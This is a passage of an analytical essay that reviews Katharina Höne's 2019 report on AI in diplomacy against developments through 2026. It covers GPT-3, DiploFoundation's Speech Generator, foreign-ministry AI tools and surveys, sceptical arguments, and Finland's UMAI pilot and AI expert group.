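Höne also wrote a narrower study in 2019, on AI in peace mediation. DiploFoundation was already connected with this field as a partner in the UN's 2018 CyberMediation Initiative, which Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter mention as background in *Machine Learning for Mediation in Armed Conflicts* (2021). They describe present-day conflicts as fragmented and fluid, with many national and international parties whose interests diverge. A mediator in such a conflict has a lot to read, and in the report on AI and diplomacy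 Höne expected language software to ease this sort of problem. But mediators also depend on every party's trust, so a biased summary could do more harm in mediation than in an ordinary briefing.

Höne wrote an article on the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and returned to AI and diplomacy in a 2022 essay for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation. She left her post as DiploFoundation's director of research in July 2023. Two months later, in her interview with CEBRI-Journal, she still recommended the three-part typology but put more emphasis on the people who make the tools.

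Höne quoted the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is "neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". The effects of an AI tool depend on who uses it, but also on decisions its makers took at each stage of development, some of which have wide political consequences. A foreign ministry therefore has to ask who chose the data, whose interests the system serves and what its makers left out, as well as how its own staff use it.

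Höne thought diplomats had asked such questions too late about social media. In the 2000s and early 2010s, ministries hurried to join the platforms, which many people hoped would help protesters bring about change, as in the Arab Spring. Serious discussion of the companies' power and the algorithms behind their services came only after that enthusiasm faded. She hoped diplomats would be "less naïve" about the next technology, and wanted more substantial conversations between governments and technology companies.

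By 2023, Höne's comments on international institutions went further than the report, which had discussed a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC. She doubted that another advisory body would be enough and suggested an international AI agency that would serve as the secretariat of a legally binding convention. Without binding law, she said, the agency would be "toothless". She also thought it might duplicate the work of bodies such as UNESCO, and that AI in general might be too broad a subject for it.

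In 2019 Höne had advised ministries to give all their diplomats a general understanding of AI. She now called for "critical literacy", meaning enough knowledge to question a technology, recognise its possible harms and the power relations around it, and find sensible uses for it. She contrasted this with learning to write prompts, the instructions people type into systems such as ChatGPT. Guides to prompt writing had multiplied since ChatGPT's release, but she doubted that the skill would secure anyone's career. She was certain that none of the advice she and her peers had received on starting university two decades earlier had lasted, though she could not recall exactly what it was.

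This is a good reason not to build a ministry's whole training programme around one product, but it does not rule out practical training. Höne herself thought it worthwhile to experiment with prompts. A diplomat who has seen a system invent a treaty clause will probably check the next clause it produces more carefully than a colleague who has only attended a lecture on the system's limits.

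## The report's claims tested by language models, 2020 to 2026

In June 2020, less than a year and a half after the report appeared, the American company OpenAI released a test version of GPT-3, a large language model. Such AI systems learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then carry out many language tasks that nobody built them for. A user describes the task in ordinary words, perhaps with an example or two. OpenAI invited people to try GPT-3 on "virtually any English language task", which cast doubt on the report's premise that every AI system does one thing.

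### GPT-3 and the Speech Generator

DiploFoundation published Höne's *GPT-3 for diplomacy?* on its blog on 24 September 2020. She had not been able to test GPT-3, so she reasoned from OpenAI's description and what others had done with it. She thought it could help diplomats search legal documents and summarise long texts. But she doubted that efficiency mattered as much in diplomacy as in business, since a delegation can prepare faster and still fail to get an agreement.

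Speech-writing was the harder test. Höne expected that GPT-3, given a speech by Jacinda Ardern or Donald Trump, would produce a text that sounded believably like the same speaker. She also expected the text to lack overall coherence, well-chosen examples, references to historic moments relevant to the occasion, and a feeling for relations between countries, which speeches often only imply. *The Guardian* had just published an article by GPT-3, but its journalists had selected and rearranged the passages. A commentator in the same newspaper suggested that 90% of the generated text had been discarded before editing began.

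Höne attributed these weaknesses to the model's design. GPT-3 mapped relationships between words without understanding what they meant. She argued that more text and computing power would improve its prediction of the next word but would not help it take the whole text into account.

That argument turned out to be wrong. The next word of a speech often depends on what the speaker promised three paragraphs earlier, so a model that gets much better at prediction also tends to become more coherent. By 2023 Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, had used ChatGPT to write talking points for an OECD meeting and found them "qualitatively close enough to be scary" when he compared them with the State Department's own, according to the Belfer Center. This was one informal comparison. Conference talking points also need less unspoken diplomatic context than a speech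 about a hostile neighbour, so Höne's doubts about context may have held for longer than her doubts about coherence.

Her alternative was a more specialised system, the Speech Generator that DiploFoundation had built for diplomats working on digital policy and cybersecurity. The user selects an opinion on each of several topics, and the software assembles a speech. It used several small algorithms, each trained for one step. One found keywords and phrases, much as a person underlines a text, another recommended paragraphs on a topic, and another summarised them. The developer, Jovan Njegic, wanted to imitate a speech-writer's reasoning, not only the finished speech.

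A user of the speech generator could find the step that had gone wrong. If the speech took up an irrelevant point about data protection, the diplomat could go back and change the choice of paragraphs, whereas GPT-3 returned a whole text to edit or reject. The generator shared a limitation with the Cognitive Trade Advisor, the 2018 prototype for trade negotiators. A speech on another subject, such as fisheries, would presumably have needed new source material and more work by the developers. Höne called the generator an illustration, not a finished application.

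### One tool for each task

When Höne's team wrote the report, a ministry needed one system to search treaties, another to translate notes and a third to answer consular emails. Even the Cognitive Trade Advisor covered only rules of origin. The report sensibly advised ministries to break their work into tasks and look for a tool for each.

Ministries can now use one model for many of those tasks. The State Department has a general chatbot, StateChat. Britain's Foreign Office has a tool that uses a language model to draft replies to routine emails about lost passports or marriage documents, and an officer approves or edits each draft. In 2019 this would have been a job for a purpose-built consular chatbot.

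Raphael Leuner, a data scientist at the German Foreign Office, told a panel in Delhi in February 2026 that his team had begun with traditional data science, such as connecting separate stores of government data, but had worked mostly on AI tools since ChatGPT appeared (Digital Watch, *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy*, 2026). Leuner thought the two years that old government IT projects took was too slow when colleagues were already using better software at home.

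A general model still needs preparation before it is much use to a ministry. It was not trained on the confidential notes on past fisheries talks, so other software has to find the relevant passages and supply them with the diplomat's question. Someone also has to check the answers. This testing has replaced the work of labelling examples before the system could be used, and a list of questions with known answers is at least as useful as it was in 2019.

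Some specialists also doubt that a language model is enough for negotiations. Charlie Posniak, a research fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, works on MOVE 37, a project to develop AI tools for negotiators. At another Delhi panel, covered in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), Posniak rejected the idea that a negotiator could "just ask an LLM". The models are opaque, and their fluency does not prove they are right about world politics. His team divides the work into research, analysis, strategy and execution, and wants to combine language models with older methods such as game theory and decision analysis.

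Like the Speech Generator, this plan splits a diplomat's work into steps that a person can inspect. Höne was wrong about how far a general model could go, but the case for dividing up the work depends instead on the user's need to see where an answer came from.

### General AI

General AI now exists by the report's own definition. The same model can translate a speech, write software, compare two draft treaties and explain a customs rule. Höne expected general AI to be far off, which was reasonable given the systems of the time, but this proved wrong within a few years. The report had based its practical advice on that expectation.

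A model that can do a wide range of work doesn't necessarily do it to a professional standard. An embassy report is valuable largely because its author has picked the two facts that headquarters needs from a week of meetings, and a model that writes fluently about all the meetings may pick the wrong two. Before choosing a product, a ministry could test a model on twenty old briefing requests, mix its notes with the ones officials wrote at the time, and ask experienced diplomats to grade them without knowing which were which.

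Models have improved so quickly since GPT-3 that a ministry would be unwise to plan on AI taking until 2040–45 to replace people in most work. Some advice to ministries still assumes a wait that long. In his December 2025 Belfer Center paper on the State Department, the former diplomat Pavel Slunkin cited estimates that AI was unlikely to replace people in most work any earlier.

### Assistance and automation

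The report's view that AI would mostly support diplomats, not replace them, has held up best. Norman Schulz of the German Foreign Office said in Delhi that AI would make processing information more efficient but would not take over foreign policy decisions. Leuner's team uses AI mainly to analyse documents for negotiations, where diplomats have to work out the positions of other countries and the influence of companies, universities and campaign groups.

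There is more automation in tasks peripheral to diplomacy. In 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson, to deliver official statements on consular matters. The State Department plans to use agentic systems, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, for administrative work, crisis response and oversight of foreign aid. Höne expected software to take over routine tasks such as administrative work, but crisis response is not that kind of task, and the level of human control over it will depend on which steps the department automates.

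Whether a system assists people or automates their work also depends on how carefully they check its output. Robyn Scott, who heads the training company Apolitical, warned the MOVE 37 panel about "sleeping at the wheel", when users stop checking a system because it is usually right. If an officer in the British consular service approves two hundred draft replies a day without reading them, the service is in effect automated, even though the official procedure is the same as for an officer who reads each draft carefully. A ministry could detect this by adding a few deliberate errors to the drafts and counting how many of them officers catch.

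Posniak named three obstacles in negotiations that better language skills alone will not remove: the parties' strategies change in response to one another, the parties sometimes deliberately misrepresent their positions, and success is hard to define when many parties want different things. Participants in DiploFoundation's 2018 discussion in Geneva had raised similar doubts.

Slunkin is more hopeful. He suggests that diplomats could practise against a simulation of the other side's negotiator, or have two AI agents run thousands of imaginary talks. The software might then estimate that mentioning an old treaty and offering a prisoner exchange would raise the chance of a deal by 34%. Such practice could help a diplomat find weak arguments. The percentage deserves much less trust, because the real negotiation happens only once and nobody can check the estimate.

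### Small states

The hope that shared tools would help small delegations was plausible in 2019, but the cost of building them was an obstacle. General-purpose models have removed much of it, since a ministry with three trade officials no longer needs a partnership with IBM to ask a computer questions about a thousand-page agreement.

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, said that its recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 countries negotiated during the pandemic, drew 55,000 public comments. She thought more help from AI would have been useful, for example to map countries' positions. A large foreign ministry could assign a team to read that many comments, but a small one might have only a language model's rough map of the positions.

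But small states have gained access to these tools without much control over them. The German Foreign Office chose to rely mainly on open-source technology, and a ministry can run an open model on its own computers instead of sending its documents to a company. Leuner worried that many of the leading open models now come from China. A small state that cannot train its own model has to choose among foreign suppliers, much as Stirling had feared at the report's launch.

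Slunkin notes that machine translation is improving quickly for widely spoken languages, but rarer ones still need closer supervision. Ramos wanted models trained on many languages because each language carries assumptions about society, and a model trained on only a few may treat individual welfare as the obvious goal when a delegation gives more weight to the community. The MOVE 37 panel discussed one response, a Swiss model trained on more than 100 languages.

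The "data poisoning" that NATO's Michael Street described at the launch has also become a practical problem. According to figures that Slunkin cites from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. If a ministry's diplomats rely on a public chatbot that draws on Russian propaganda, the propagandists can mislead them without breaking into the ministry's system. A large ministry has regional experts who may notice a false claim, but in a small one the person who asks the chatbot may be the only one available to check its answer.

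An audience member asked the MOVE 37 panel how unequal access to data would affect the balance of power. Michael McQuade, who runs the programme behind the project, replied that AI tools could give negotiators an advantage and might worsen inequalities of information unless the tools spread widely. Small and large delegations gained access to language models at the same time, and no published comparison shows whether small delegations have obtained better agreements since then.

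### What foreign ministries do now

The State Department has the most ambitious published plan, a strategy for data and AI released on 30 September 2025. It covers StateChat, a collection of tools called AI.State, and AI systems for classified work. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the department would include AI in diplomats' education and add workshops and simulations of real situations. The department's data-sharing platform already held more than 1,400 data assets. A dashboard will track progress against the strategy's milestones.

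Germany began by placing staff inside the ministries. In 2021 the federal government decided to set up data laboratories, and it created 16, including the one at the Foreign Office where Leuner works. He said that data scientists were still rare in foreign ministries elsewhere. He argued mainly that the arrangement keeps developers close to the diplomats who will use a tool, so they can build it together.

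The German laboratory resembles the "small and agile" unit that Höne recommended, and the American plan to train diplomats resembles her advice to give all of them a basic understanding of AI. Neither resemblance is evidence that her report influenced the programmes, because the laboratory came from a decision covering the whole federal government and the State Department linked its strategy to White House orders. The report's "AI champions" have no obvious counterpart in either programme.

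Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas (2025), in *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy*, surveyed the users themselves. They emailed a questionnaire to people in diplomatic work and received 39 responses, from ambassadors to trainees, with some staff of international organisations and think tanks. The published percentages fit 38 answers to most questions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How often do you use AI tools? | Daily 39.5%, weekly 21.1%, monthly 21.1%, rarely 10.5%, never 7.9% |
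| Which tools do you use? | Language processing 71.1%, text generation 55.3%, chatbots 18.4%, predictive analytics 10.5% |
| What will AI do to your role? | Make the work easier about 58%, empower me significantly 21%, no effect about 11%, diminish my role about 8% |
| What support do you need? | Training in basic AI concepts 63%, paid access to analytical tools 32%, training in negotiation simulation 21% |

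The sample is too small to describe diplomats in general, and people who already use AI may have been more willing to answer. Still, the results fit what Höne's team expected fairly well. Language tools, which the team considered the most promising, were the most common, and only four respondents used predictive analytics.

The most common obstacle was a lack of training or resources, which 22 respondents named, compared with 19 each for data privacy and cybersecurity. Basic training was also the most common request, six years after the report. This supports Höne's choice of priority, at least among these respondents. It also suggests that many diplomats started using the tools before their employers taught them how.

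Slunkin goes further than Höne, wanting every American officer to receive regular AI training and promotion to depend partly on AI literacy and successful use of the tools. The training is easy to defend, but linking promotion to use is riskier because it would give ambitious diplomats a reason to use AI where a phone call would work better.

Ministries still seem to know more about what they have introduced than about whether it works. Scott described a survey of 5,000 public servants, not specifically diplomats, in which more than 90% saw great potential in AI but only 26% said they understood their country's ethical frameworks for it. Many pilot projects had no systematic evaluation. The State Department's dashboard could also fail to show whether AI works if its milestones count only new tools and courses. The report's input indicators had the same weakness.

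### The case for caution

Sevin and Eken (2024), in *Yet another turn?*, argue that people should first identify what diplomacy needs and then ask whether AI can help, instead of asking how diplomacy should adapt to AI. They expect that researchers and ministries will otherwise favour the parts of diplomacy that suit a computer and neglect the parts that depend on people.

Their cautionary example is Second Life, an online virtual world that opened in 2003. Sweden and several other countries opened embassies there, all of which had closed by the time Sevin and Eken wrote. They accept that generative AI will have much larger effects, so the comparison does not show that diplomats will abandon it. About four in five survey respondents used AI tools at least monthly, which suggests they will not. But Second Life is a good warning against treating the adoption of a technology as an achievement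 in itself.

The report had advised ministries to determine their needs before looking for software, and the two sceptics agree. They differ more with Höne over what diplomacy needs most, which for Sevin and Eken is trust. People build it slowly, through personal contact and knowledge of each other's history. Sevin and Eken point to Jordan and Israel, which moved from conflict towards co-operation over water in the 1990s after building trust. In experiments with the board game *Diplomacy*, by contrast, software measured trust mainly by whether a player had kept earlier promises. A real ambassador may also need to know why a promise was broken and what the other government risked by making it.

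Sevin and Eken also object that states rely on commercial companies whose interests differ from their own, and that users cannot see how a model reaches its answers. Posniak shares the second concern because someone has to answer for the result of a negotiation. Scott thought users could work around this lack of transparency. That is probably true for summarising public comments, where an official can check the originals, but less true for advice on when to make a concession.

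Sevin and Eken cite 2023 estimates that chatbots invented content between 3% and 27% of the time, but these are a poor guide to current models. The argument about trust holds up better because it does not depend on the models making mistakes. Even a perfect summary of the other side's position cannot give that side's negotiator a reason to take a political risk.

### Finland in 2026

Finland's foreign ministry, which commissioned Höne's report, began a pilot of an AI assistant called UMAI on 13 October 2026. The assistant runs in a secure environment approved for classified information at level IV, Finland's lowest classification level (Helsinki Times' *Foreign Ministry introduces secure AI system for classified government data* (2026)). The ministry is testing it for a secure platform that the whole state administration will share, according to Demokraatti's *Ulkoministeriö otti koekäyttöön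 tekoälyavustajan* (2026). Sharing the cost between departments makes sense for a small country, although supporters of common trade tools had hoped for sharing between states.

The foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, had also set up an expert group in September on what AI means for Finland's foreign and security policy. Patrik Gayer of the company NestAI chaired it, and its members included Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the economist Luis Garicano. Valtonen said people had discussed AI's effects on work and the economy more than its effects on the balance of power and the security of states (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*). In the 2019 report's terms, she was asking about AI as part of the environment.

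The group delivered its report, *Tekoäly, geopolitiikka ja Suomi* ("AI, geopolitics and Finland"), on 30 November. Much of the advice described in Demokraatti's *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille* (2026) concerns data centres. The group wants Finland to prepare 50 sites so that companies do not have to negotiate separately with several authorities. It argues that Finland has the electricity grid, clean power, cool climate and land that builders need, but that the advantage is temporary because builders currently choose sites by how fast they can build. It advises against attracting builders with discounted electricity.

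The group also recommended continued investment in infrastructure, skilled people and innovation, and a national AI strategy that the government can change quickly. Demokraatti reported no advice on how the foreign ministry should use AI or train its diplomats, and such advice was not part of Valtonen's mandate. Under Bjola's 2020 distinction, the group's work falls under foreign policy and the UMAI pilot under diplomacy.
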